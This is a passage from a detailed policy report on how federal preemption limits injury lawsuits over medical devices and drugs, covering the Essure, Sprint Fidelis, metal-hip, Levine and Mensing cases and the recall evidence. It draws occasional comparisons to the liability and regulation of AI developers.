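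In *McLaughlin v. Bayer Corporation* (2017), Judge Padova compared the training claim with the FDA-approved documents line by line. Essure's instructions limited its use to doctors skilled with a hysteroscope, the instrument used to place the coils, but Padova held that this did not oblige Bayer to check a doctor's skills before training. The training manual instructed doctors to see their patients again after three months but did not require Bayer to make sure they did. Both parts of the claim were therefore preempted. The women could still allege that Bayer had skipped required simulator sessions or supervised procedures, provided they could connect this to their injuries. The claim depended on what the manual required rather than on whether a careful company would have trained doctors better, which is the test under ordinary negligence law.

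The women in California's state courts did worse with many of the same arguments:

| Claim | Federal court in Philadelphia, by October 2017 | California state court, by April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Survived | Survived only as failure to report injuries to the FDA |
| Negligent training of doctors | Survived in part | Dismissed |
| Misleading advertising and broken promises about the device | Survived | Dismissed |
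| Manufacturing defects | Dismissed | Dismissed |

The disagreement over advertising is the most striking, because women in both courts complained about many of the same phrases, including "worry free". In Alameda County Superior Court's *Essure Product Cases* (2018), Judge Winifred Smith ruled that such a claim could succeed only if the advertisement differed from the FDA-approved label, and that the women had not shown a real difference. She would not consider whether Bayer had withheld injury reports from the FDA, because courts may not reopen an approval. Bloomberg Law's *Bayer Gets Essure Claims Sharply Limited in California* (2018) reported that her rulings left some 13,000 plaintiffs with one viable claim. Bayer called that claim "factually meritless".

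*FDA Updates on Essure Postmarketing Study* (Mezher, 2019) reports that in February 2016, after thousands of complaints, the FDA ordered Bayer to study Essure's risks and announced that the device would need a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. In April 2018, the FDA restricted sales to providers who agreed to go through a checklist of risks with each patient. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year. The new warning did little to help the claims of women who already had the implant, because Smith compared each advertisement with the label in use at the time, and *Riegel* barred the women from arguing that the older label should have said more.

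### What the surviving claims were worth

One surviving claim was enough for plaintiffs to get discovery, and Bayer later released hundreds of documents from the California case. Bloomberg Law's *Bayer Warned of Essure Complaint Rise Long Before Sales Halt (3)* (2020) quotes a 2013 email in which a senior manager of product surveillance predicted a large increase in injury reports that the FDA would "certainly" notice. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA who testified as an expert for the women, concluded that Bayer's complaint-handling system was flawed. Bayer disputed this and cited doctors and experts who blamed improper placement of the coils, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bayer Warned of Essure Complaint Rise Long Before Sales Halt*.

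The lawsuits also produced new injury reports. Bayer told the FDA that social media posts it had been receiving in the litigation since November 2016 described injuries it had to report. In April 2020, the FDA gave the company a year to process the posts, and that summer the agency began publishing the results. So lawsuits still uncovered information despite the shield, but only where a court had let some claim through.

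On August 20, 2020, Bayer announced that it would pay about $1.6 billion to resolve the Essure litigation, without admitting wrongdoing. It had reached agreements covering about 90% of nearly 39,000 claims, and the sum included an allowance for the rest (MPO, 2020). That is roughly $41,000 per claim before legal fees. The total was more than Bayer had paid for Conceptus (Claims Journal, *Bayer to Pay $1.6 Billion to End U.S. Suits Over Contraceptive*, 2020). Two months earlier, a federal judge in New York had dismissed a group of Essure suits as preempted (HarrisMartin, *N.Y. Federal Judge Dismisses Multi-Plaintiff Essure Case; Appeal Filed*, 2020).

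Bayer probably paid for much the same reason as Medtronic. Tens of thousands of weak claims add up to a serious risk if even one theory might reach a jury in a large state. A patient whose device injured only a few people has no such leverage, and few lawyers will spend years looking for a federal violation for one client. So compensation depended heavily on how many others had sued, in which court, and when. Medtronic's settlement covered claims pending on October 15, 2010. A Sprint Fidelis patient in Minnesota who first called a lawyer a week later would have had no such offer and would have faced the Eighth Circuit's ruling.

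## Whether patients were safer or less safe after the device ruling

The heart-lead and Essure settlements show what compensation some patients received after *Riegel*, but not whether the ruling led to more injuries. Supporters of the 2009 bill to reverse the ruling expected device makers to take less care once they had less to fear from lawsuits. Faegre Drinker's *What's Legal After Riegel*, a defense of the ruling by industry lawyers, objected that the press had focused on "sympathetic stories of uncompensated injuries".

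There seems to be no study that isolates the ruling's effect on injuries, recalls or injury reports, so the available evidence is indirect. Such a study would be hard to do. The ruling applied nationwide and manufacturers sell the same devices in every state, so no state can serve as a comparison. Several federal appeals courts had blocked similar suits before 2008, which makes the ruling a smaller change than it looks. And if a company took less care over a design it began in 2008, patients might not have felt the effects for years.

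### How companies and doctors responded

The ruling probably reduced lawsuits. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compared devices with premarket approval, which *Riegel* protected, with high-risk devices that had only 510(k) clearance. After 2008, a company's chance of facing active mass litigation over a given type of device in a given year fell by 3.1 percentage points for approved devices relative to cleared ones.

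The data cover only suits that federal courts grouped together, and just 16 of the companies faced any. Some of the relative fall may reflect a surge in suits over cleared products, such as pelvic mesh and metal hips, rather than a drop in suits over approved ones.

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after the device ruling, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones. They also found changes in how doctors used devices, which fits the idea that the ruling shifted liability from manufacturers to doctors, whom patients may still sue.

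Neither study shows what happened to patients. The extra approvals probably meant both that more people got a device that helped them and that companies released some devices they would once have held back as too risky.

### Why two recall studies seem to disagree

Researchers often use recalls as a measure of safety. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval, and eight had been exempt from review. The three researchers concluded that the system needed reform, and Zuckerman (2011) presented the findings to a Senate committee that April.

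Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that cleared devices were less risky than approved ones, though they had expected to confirm the opposite. Their study covered all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 through 2017 and followed them to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
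| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled at least once for the most serious category of risk | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a most-serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

After adjustment for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the rate of recall and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

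The studies can both be right. Zuckerman and colleagues measured each route's share of all serious recalls, while Dubin and colleagues measured the recall risk per device. Cleared devices outnumbered approved ones by 91 to one in the later study. If every device had been equally likely to be recalled, cleared devices would have made up 99% of those recalled, but they made up 97%. So most recalls involve cleared devices, but a typical approved device is more likely to be recalled than a typical cleared one.

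The risk per device also depends on what counts as a device. When a maker significantly changes a cleared device, the new version counts as a separate device, but when a maker changes an approved device through a supplement, the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval. An approved device can therefore go through dozens of versions, any of which might fail, and still count as one device.

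An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues found approved devices safer, but Dubin and colleagues suspect that it counted supplements as separate devices. It reported nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years, with a 0.45% chance of a most-serious recall. That implies about 27 recalls, almost the same as the 28 that Dubin and colleagues counted among only 310 devices. The studies cover different periods, but most of the disagreement seems to come from how many devices each one counted.

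Neither way of counting measures the effect of liability. Approved devices are inherently more dangerous, since a heart lead that breaks can kill a patient, while a broken wheelchair usually does not. The FDA also watches them more closely after sale, which may uncover more problems. A high recall rate can even be a sign of care, if companies are acting quickly when they learn of defects. To measure the effect of liability, researchers would have to compare similar devices with different exposure to lawsuits, and neither study did that.

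A recall also does little to support a patient's parallel claim. Writing on a defense lawyers' blog, Baird (2024) cites decisions holding that a recall creates no presumption that the maker violated FDA requirements.

### How much review the shield rested on

The *Riegel* majority stressed how thoroughly the FDA had examined Medtronic's catheter. Many approved devices have had much less scrutiny in their current form. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers approvals of pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants from 1979 through 2012. The FDA approved only 77 of these devices through original applications. Most of the new cardiac implants doctors were using had reached the market as supplements to those approvals, according to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*. The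 Sprint Fidelis lead reached the market this way.

Dubin and colleagues report that the median approved device has between 6.5 and 50 supplements, depending on the study, and that supplements often rely on weak clinical data or none. After enough of these changes, the device a surgeon implants may be essentially different from the one originally reviewed. Yet an approved supplement can give the manufacturer the same protection from lawsuits. A similar problem could arise if a regulator reviewed an AI model and the developer then updated it every month under a lighter procedure. The developer would keep its protection while the regulator knew less and less about the model.

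Devices with many changes seem to fail more often. *Trading Safety for Innovation and Access* (2017) estimates that, at best, 4.6% to 6% of approved devices will fail in a way that threatens death or serious permanent harm. The devices most likely to fail were complex cardiovascular devices and those whose makers had changed them often and quickly through certain supplements. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures, because a complicated device may need more changes and have more ways to break.

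The FDA's records make it hard to tell whether patients were safer after the ruling. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* gives the example of the HeartMate II, a pump for failing hearts. In 2012, the pump underwent the most serious type of recall because a part called a bend relief was coming loose. A supplement two years earlier had changed the design around that part, but the FDA's database does not link the supplement to the recall.

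### Injury reports that the public could not see

The public count of device injuries was badly incomplete for twenty years, which limits its use here even though counting injuries would seem better than counting recalls. The FDA normally puts makers' injury reports in a searchable public database. In the 1990s, the agency had about 15 people to review thousands of reports a month, so it let the makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. From 1999, it kept those summaries out of the database. Kaiser Health News revealed the program in March 2019, and the FDA ended it that June.

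By then the hidden files held 5.8 million reports, according to Galasso and Luo, and 39% of them involved injuries or deaths. The public database received 8.2 million reports over the same period. Anyone using it to compare injuries before and after *Riegel* would have missed about two in five reports. The gap was probably largest for implants and other high-risk devices, which matter most here, because the program covered a disproportionate number of them.

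The secrecy also affected lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that mass litigation became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that hidden reports made no difference. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the database for patterns of injury, and they could not search reports the FDA had not published. Doctors choosing between devices could not see those reports either. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies used the program to save effort and rarely to hide serious incidents. Galasso and Luo found no sign in the data that companies with more serious incidents used it more.

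AI developers' incident reports could be just as hard for the public to see. California's SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, so people outside government will depend on what officials choose to summarize.

### Two metal hips

Metal-on-metal hip implants seem to offer a comparison between the two review routes. In these implants, a metal ball turns in a metal cup, and particles that wear off can damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold its ASR XL hip in the United States with 510(k) clearance, so patients could bring any claim their state allowed. Smith & Nephew's Birmingham device had premarket approval, so its patients could bring only claims that *Riegel* did not bar.

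| | DePuy ASR XL | Smith & Nephew Birmingham Hip Resurfacing |
|---|---|---|
| American sales began | 2005 | 2006 |
| Operation | Replaces the whole joint | Caps the top of the thigh bone |
| Implants needing replacement within five years | About 13% | Around 5% |
| Withdrawal | Worldwide recall in August 2010 | Smaller sizes withdrawn in June 2015 |
| Lawsuits | Settlement of about $2.5 billion in 2013 for some 8,000 patients | A federal judge dismissed some claims in 2018 and allowed others |

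The ASR's failure rate comes from the National Joint Registry of England and Wales, which DePuy cited when it recalled the device. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR XL or a related ASR implant. The Birmingham figure is a rough estimate from national registries. Women did worse than men, and when Smith & Nephew withdrew the smaller sizes, it also told surgeons to stop using the device in women.

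The ASR patients had much stronger claims. In March 2013, a Los Angeles jury awarded one of them $8.3 million on a design claim, which *Riegel* would have blocked for an approved device. A month later, a Chicago jury found for DePuy in another case. DePuy's settlement that November came to more than $300,000 per patient, compared with about $33,000 for the heart leads and $41,000 for Essure. The gap is partly due to the injuries, since the DePuy settlement covered only patients who had already needed another operation. The litigation also revealed a 2011 internal DePuy estimate that nearly 40% of the implants would fail within five years.

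None of this shows that approval or liability caused the difference in failure rates. Surgeons chose resurfacing mainly for younger, active men, whose larger bones suit it. The ASR had a shallower cup than its competitors, which made it more likely to fail if the surgeon set it at a poor angle. Both companies had finished their designs before 2008, so *Riegel* cannot have influenced either design.

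A better comparison is between two versions of DePuy's ASR that used the same cup. The resurfacing version needed premarket approval in the United States, and the FDA declined to approve it in 2009, while Americans were still receiving the cup as part of the ASR XL. In this case, the fuller review blocked a bad cup that clearance had allowed, and the prospect of unlimited lawsuits had not stopped DePuy from selling it.

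FDA approval did not guarantee safety either. Much of the agency's evidence for the Birmingham device came from the patients of one British surgeon, who had helped invent it.

### Devices that lost their legal protection

The best evidence on whether liability makes devices safer comes from the FDA's occasional decisions to move a whole type of device into a lower risk class, which affect liability in the opposite direction to *Riegel*. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared the types the FDA moved with similar types it left alone.

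When the FDA moved devices such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I, their makers no longer needed 510(k) clearance. They also lost a legal defense, because in the 1990s many courts still gave cleared devices substantial protection from lawsuits. Reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison devices, whereas injuries should have risen if light review had been keeping these devices safe. Deaths seem to have fallen too, although they were too rare for a precise estimate.

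Rogers attributes much of this improvement to liability, for two reasons. Safety improved most at large companies, which can pay damages and so have more to lose in court. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after the legal protection had gone, safety did not change, so removing the review alone apparently made no difference.

This is fairly persuasive, but it concerns simple, familiar products. Results were less encouraging when the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, which usually replaced premarket approval with clearance. Serious injuries showed no consistent change, and hospitalizations appeared to rise in the preferred estimate. Safety improved more for older types of device, whose weaknesses the industry already understood. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II made it more dangerous unless it had existed for at least about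 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. Frontier AI models are far younger, so these findings are a poor argument for relying on lawsuits alone.

Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits may lead companies to make safer products. Devices introduced during mass litigation had fewer reports of death and injury than earlier ones, and those reports were less severe on average. Devices introduced after the litigation ended did better still. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients received each device. If surgeons used a company's new products less because of the bad publicity, or avoided them for the sickest patients, the reports would have improved even if the devices had not.

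Patents provide a check that does not depend on how often surgeons use a device. During litigation, companies filed more patents whose titles or summaries mentioned safety or a problem to solve, and these made up a larger share of their filings. The increase ended when the litigation ended.

### What liability did to innovation

The Heritage Foundation had warned that reversing *Riegel* would stifle medical innovation. Lawsuits do delay new products. Galasso and Luo found that a company facing mass litigation became about 40% less likely to submit a new device of the same type to the FDA. The drop among its competitors was about half as large. Litigation lasted about seven years on average, so patients could wait a long time for an improved version.

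Part of the delay may be tactical. A redesign can look like an admission that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a suit. Rule 407 limits the use of a redesign as evidence in federal court, but state rules vary, and plaintiffs' lawyers can find other uses for it.

However, companies did not slow down in other product areas or file fewer patents, and they returned to their earlier rate of new products around the second year after the litigation ended. For approved devices, the slowdown disappeared after *Riegel*. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits were mostly about manufacturing, which gives a company less reason to hold back a new design.

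Their study covers what happens once patients sue. The threat of a suit also affects companies that are never sued, and Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies that found it encourages research on balance. Among large American companies in the 1980s, those with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research. In states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors had less reason to demand safer equipment. So Heritage was right that lawsuits can delay a particular device, but there is little evidence that they slow the industry as a whole.

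*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2010), by Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman, makes the strongest economic argument for combining FDA review with immunity. They argue that if the FDA already requires more safety than companies would choose under the threat of lawsuits, lawsuits raise the price without making the product safer. They tested this on childhood vaccines, whose makers gained protection from most suits in 1988, and found that prices fell with no sign of a loss in safety.

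The result depends on the regulator setting a demanding standard, and it comes from vaccines, which have a federal compensation program. It therefore supports immunity after strict review when injured people have another source of compensation.

### The shield for suppliers of implant materials

Liability most clearly harmed innovation when it fell on companies that had little to do with the product. In the 1980s, a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. DuPont generally won, but its defense cost millions, and it had earned only a few cents per implant. It and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

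*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared technologies before and after this increase in suppliers' risk. Innovation in medical implants fell sharply, while patenting in the polymers did not change significantly. Implants were a tiny market with a huge legal risk for polymer suppliers, so it made sense for them to leave. Implant makers could not easily replace the materials.

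Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the act, a supplier of raw materials or components for an implant is generally immune from patients' suits if it did not make or sell the implant and if what it supplied met the agreed specifications. These include the terms of its contract with the implant maker and can include specifications the supplier published itself.

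American law already shields some defendants that follow a private standard, sometimes one they wrote themselves. But the implant maker decides whether to buy the material, and patients can still sue the maker if the implant fails, so the maker has a strong reason to reject a lax specification. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the developer that designed and trained the model would have received the immunity, and no other company with money at stake would have had to accept its protocol.

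## Drug labels: brand-name makers stay liable, generic makers mostly do not

Congress wrote a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but has never written one for prescription drugs. A drug company that claims federal law preempts a failure-to-warn suit therefore has to argue implied preemption, usually by showing that it could not have added the missing warning without breaking federal law. Brand-name makers often fail to show this, because the FDA lets them strengthen a warning on their own. Generic makers usually succeed, because they have to copy the brand's label. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic.

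### How a company writes and changes a drug label

In drug law, the "label" includes the leaflet that tells doctors how to use the drug and what can go wrong. The company drafts it and submits it with the application to sell the drug. The FDA often asks for changes before approving the exact text.

The most serious risks go in a box at the top of a drug's label, and the rest go under headings that reflect how serious they are and how good the evidence is. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains the system in an opinion reprinted in Merck's *Appendix* (2025). To put a risk under Warnings and Precautions, a company needs "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug. To list it under Adverse Reactions, the company needs only "some basis to believe" that the drug causes it. A company may not list every conceivable risk, because speculative risks could obscure the important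 ones or scare patients away from a useful drug.

A drug company needs FDA approval before it makes a major change to an approved label. But under the "changes being effected" rule, a brand-name maker can add or strengthen a warning as soon as it files the paperwork, and the FDA decides afterward whether to accept the change. The change must reflect "newly acquired information", which can be a new analysis of data the agency already has. Companies usually consult the FDA first. Until 2007, the agency could not order a company to revise the label of a drug already on sale. Congress then gave it that power but left companies responsible for keeping their labels up to date.

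### Diana Levine's injury

Diana Levine was a professional musician in Vermont. In April 2000, she went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Phenergan, Wyeth's brand of the antinausea drug promethazine. She was no better, so she returned later that day, and a physician assistant injected a second dose directly into a vein, a method called IV push. Some of the drug entered an artery, where it causes gangrene. Doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm.

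Clinicians can avoid almost all of this risk by adding the drug to a saline drip, which will not flow properly unless the needle is in a vein. Phenergan's label included a warning about gangrene and amputation, and advised that injecting through the tubing of a working drip was "usually preferable". But it did not specifically warn against IV push. Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth. The trial judge told jurors they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. The jurors awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for the settlement.

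In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the judgment against Wyeth. Wyeth argued that it could not have strengthened the label without breaking federal law, but Justice Stevens answered that the label-change rule allowed the change. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967. It could have analyzed the cases as they accumulated and added a stronger warning. Neither Wyeth nor the federal government could name a case in which the FDA had acted against a company for strengthening a warning under the rule.

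According to Stevens, Wyeth wrongly believed that the FDA was primarily responsible for drug labels. Under federal law, he wrote, "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". The FDA could still reject a new warning, but a company would need "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so. Wyeth had none, since it had never proposed a materially stronger warning about IV push.

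Wyeth also argued that Levine's suit would obstruct the FDA's work. It relied on the preamble to a January 2006 labeling rule, in which the FDA declared that its approval of a label was both a floor and a ceiling and so preempted conflicting state law. The majority gave this statement no weight. When the FDA proposed the rule in 2000, it had said the rule would not preempt state law, and it reversed itself without asking for comments. It also did not explain how lawsuits had interfered with its work in the decades they had coexisted with federal regulation. As recently as 1998, it had described its labeling standards as minimums. Stevens added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew far more about their own products.

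Justice Breyer joined the majority but noted that the FDA might still make a label a ceiling by issuing a specific regulation.

### The case for deferring to the FDA

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Scalia. Alito thought the real question was whether a jury could overrule the FDA's judgment that IV push was safe if clinicians followed the label. The Court had deferred to the FDA's approval of a device the year before in *Riegel*, and he thought the agency's approval of a drug deserved the same deference.

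The FDA had also considered IV push. In 1975, its officials, who knew of five amputations, told Wyeth that Phenergan should not come in a syringe system designed for that method. The two sides settled on better instructions instead. An advisory committee recommended a further warning in 1976, and in 1987 the FDA told Wyeth to limit how fast clinicians injected the drug. In Alito's view, the FDA had approved a set of methods for clinicians to choose from. The Court had barred a suit over a similar set of options in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where a regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The majority answered that the regulator in *Geier* had adopted a formal rule that explained its reasons.

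Alito also repeated Scalia's argument that juries never see the patients a product has helped, and warned that each of the fifty states could demand a different label. He noted that the approved label for a cancer drug made from mustard gas let doctors inject it directly into a vein, and found it odd that a Vermont jury could be stricter about an antinausea drug. He was not convinced that a stronger label would have saved Levine's arm, because the physician assistant had given her more than the recommended dose, in the crook of the elbow, where arteries run close to veins, and had kept going after she complained of burning.

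Alito was probably right that the FDA had paid more attention to IV push than the lower courts found, but this does not show that it would have refused a stronger warning. In September 2009, six months after the ruling, the FDA required a boxed warning about gangrene on injectable promethazine. Alito's point about unseen patients is also weaker for warnings than for designs, because doctors with a good reason to use IV push could still have done so after the verdict. Overwarning can do harm, but IV push was a known cause of amputation, not a speculative one.

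### What counts as proof that the FDA would have refused

The Court did not define "clear evidence" in *Levine*. It returned to the question in a case about Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. Fosamax slows the breakdown of old bone, which helps patients keep bone mass but may also stop tiny cracks from healing. Some patients' thigh bones broke with little or no force.

According to Merck's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the company raised this possibility with the FDA before the agency approved Fosamax in 1995. In September 2008, Merck asked to add the fractures to the Adverse Reactions list and to describe them at more length under Warnings and Precautions. The FDA agreed to the first request in 2009 but refused the second. Merck's proposed text repeatedly mentioned "stress fractures", and the agency objected that these might not be the same injury. After reviewing more evidence,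 the FDA had Merck add a warning about atypical thigh fractures in early 2011. Patients who were injured before the warning was added sued Merck.

In 2019, the justices unanimously sent the case back. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, they held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The refusal must also be an action taken under authority Congress gave the agency, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2019), so an official's doubts in a phone call would presumably not be enough.

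This test rewards a company for being open with the regulator, because one that withheld its evidence cannot rely on the refusal.

### How courts applied the test in 2025 and 2026

In the Fosamax litigation, a trial judge ruled for Merck under the new test in 2022, but the Third Circuit reversed in September 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, a law firm's critique of the ruling, explains that the FDA's refusal letter was ambiguous. The agency might have doubted the science, or might only have thought "stress fractures" was the wrong name for the injury. The Third Circuit held that in such a close case it had to choose the reading that let the patients' claims proceed. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2025, which left it in force for 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's' *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t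 Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

Merck complained that this put manufacturers in an impossible position, since a plaintiff's lawyer can always suggest other wording that the FDA might have accepted. It also argued that since 2007 the FDA has had to start discussions with a company when the agency thinks a label needs a new warning. Merck reasoned that if the FDA rejects a warning and proposes no alternative, it must believe that no warning is necessary.

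That inference is reasonable, but not the only one. A company that receives an FDA refusal letter can fix the problems and reapply, and Merck could have described the same risk without the disputed term. A company that can still reapply has not really shown that federal law prevented it from warning. Even so, the Third Circuit's presumption makes the defense hard to win unless the FDA writes very clear letters, and companies cannot control how clearly the FDA writes.

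In 2025, a federal judge in North Carolina held that federal law preempted the remaining failure-to-warn claims against Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus. According to the law firm Dechert, Merck won because the plaintiffs did not identify newly acquired information that would have allowed the company to change the label, or when that information emerged. Without such information, Merck could not have changed the label under the rule that had defeated Wyeth's defense.

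Thousands of women allege that Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive, caused meningiomas, which are tumors in the lining of the brain. Pfizer had asked the FDA for permission to add a warning about them, and the agency refused. Pfizer told the court that this was "a clear preemption case" (Drugwatch, *Depo-Provera Lawsuits Face Early Hurdle*, 2025).

The case became less clear on December 12, 2025, when the FDA approved a meningioma warning, ten weeks after the lawyers had argued the motion. The judge asked both sides to explain what difference the approval made, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 30* (2026). The women could argue that the agency would have accepted a warning sooner if Pfizer had made a better case for one. Pfizer could answer that the earlier refusal was binding at the time, and that the FDA was unlikely to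 have accepted a warning years before, on weaker evidence. In February 2026, the manufacturers still maintained that they could not have changed the label without the FDA's approval, according to Mealey's' *Drugmakers Argue Claims In Depo-Provera MDL Are Preempted By Federal Law* (2026).

In *Pretrial Order No. 30A* (2026), issued in June, the judge postponed her decision on preemption because the parties had reached a general agreement. They signed a settlement on July 22, without admission of fault, when about 6,300 cases were pending. *Case Management Order No. 14* (2026) still listed the preemption question as undecided on August 10. Many of the women may therefore settle without learning whether they had a valid claim, as the Sprint Fidelis patients with appeals pending did in 2010.

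### Why generic makers escape

About 90% of American prescriptions are for generic drugs. Under a 1984 law, a generic maker can skip most clinical trials if it shows that its drug is equivalent to a brand-name one. In return, its label must be the same as the brand's. A generic maker can use the "changes being effected" rule only for label changes that the brand has already made or the FDA has ordered.

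Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems sold under the brand name Reglan, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe, often permanent disorder that causes involuntary movements. Up to 29% of people who take the drug for that long may develop it. The two women sued the generic makers for failing to warn of this danger.

The Supreme Court ruled against patients suing generic drug makers in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), by five votes to four. Justice Thomas wrote that the companies could not "independently" satisfy state law, because federal law required them to keep the brand's wording. The FDA told the Court that the companies should have asked it to strengthen the label for all makers of the drug. Thomas replied that asking would not have satisfied state law, which required a better label, and that nobody could know how the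 agency would have responded.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the companies had not even asked the FDA for a stronger warning. In *Levine*, the chance that the FDA would later reject a warning had not protected Wyeth, so she saw no reason why the chance that it would reject a request should protect PLIVA. Her argument has some force, since a company that says nothing about a known danger is in a different position from one that asked for a new warning and was refused. But Thomas's rule reflects a real difference, because Wyeth, unlike the generic makers, could have given doctors its warning while the FDA was still reviewing it.

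Karen Bartlett tried a different theory, defective design. In 2004, she took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and developed a reaction that destroyed around two-thirds of her skin. She spent months in a coma and lost most of her sight. A New Hampshire jury awarded her $21 million, but in *Mutual v. Bartlett* (2013) the Supreme Court overturned the award, again by five to four. Mutual, the manufacturer, could not change the chemical, because then it would no longer be the same drug, and it could not change the label either. An appeals court had said Mutual could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling sulindac at all. Justice Alito rejected this argument because it would make the impossibility defense meaningless. Any company could avoid a conflict between the two laws by leaving the market.

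In 2012, The New York Times reported on Debbie Schork, a deli worker in Indiana who lost her hand to gangrene after a nurse injected her with promethazine, the same drug that caused Diana Levine to lose her arm. Schork had received a generic version, and a court threw out her case. Neither woman had chosen which version she got. Even patients who take pills usually have little choice, because state laws allow or require pharmacists to substitute a generic, and insurers may not pay for the brand.

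| | Brand-name drug | Generic drug |
|---|---|---|
| Can the maker strengthen a warning on its own? | Yes, if it has new information | No |
| Failure-to-warn claim | Can proceed unless the maker proves that federal law stood in the way | Federal law preempts it |
| Claim that the maker was late in copying a stronger brand warning | Does not arise | Some courts allow it |
| Claim over the drug's design | Courts disagree | Federal law usually preempts it |
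| Claim over a contaminated or badly made batch | Can proceed | Can proceed |

Courts disagree about whether federal law preempts design claims against brand-name makers, because they also need the FDA's permission to change a drug's formula. In *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015), the Sixth Circuit relied on that requirement to hold that federal law preempted a design claim over a contraceptive patch.

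The claim over late copying resembles a parallel claim over a device. In *Fulgenzi v. PLIVA* (2013), the same court let a woman sue PLIVA for not copying a stronger Reglan warning that the FDA had approved in 2004. PLIVA was both allowed and required to copy it. The Fifth Circuit has rejected such claims.

### Attempts to close the gap

In November 2013, the FDA proposed to let generic makers strengthen warnings on their own. Brand and generic labels would have differed until the agency decided which wording everyone should use. The proposal would also have undone *Mensing*, since generic makers could no longer have argued that federal law barred them from strengthening their warnings.

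The generic industry fought the proposed rule. A study for its trade association estimated that it would cost about $4 billion a year, mostly because of lawsuits. Companies also warned that some of them would stop making cheap drugs and that conflicting labels would confuse doctors. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018, citing similar concerns.

Those concerns had some merit. Generics are cheap partly because their makers do not repeat the brand's research, and many of these makers have little data of their own on side effects. But the withdrawal left a problem that gets worse as a drug ages. Once generics take most of the market, the brand's maker has less reason to study the drug and may stop selling it. If it does, no company can strengthen the warning without the FDA. In 2020, Congress addressed part of this problem by giving the agency a way to update the labels of some generics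 whose brand had left the market.

Drugs can receive serious new warnings after generic versions are already on sale. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had petitioned for the 2013 proposal, counted 53 such drugs that received a boxed warning between January 2008 and March 2013. The law requires generic labels to match the brand-name label, but Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Xiaochun Li, in *Consistency in the Safety Labeling of Bioequivalent Medications* (2013), found discrepancies in about two-thirds of the drugs that had several manufacturers. Many of the differences were small, and the study did not measure whether they hurt anyone, but it does show that companies don't always update their labels promptly even when they have a duty to. No study seems to have established whether generic makers became less careful after *Mensing*.

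Some patients who took a generic have sued the brand's maker instead, arguing that it wrote the label their doctor relied on. Most courts reject these claims because the company did not make or sell what the patient took. The California Supreme Court accepted one in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), brought for twins whose mother had taken a generic version of an asthma drug to prevent early labor. The court reasoned that only the brand's maker could have strengthened the warning and that the company knew generic makers would have to copy its label. Massachusetts allows such claims only if the brand's maker was reckless. Alabama's highest court also accepted them, but the legislature overruled it in 2015.

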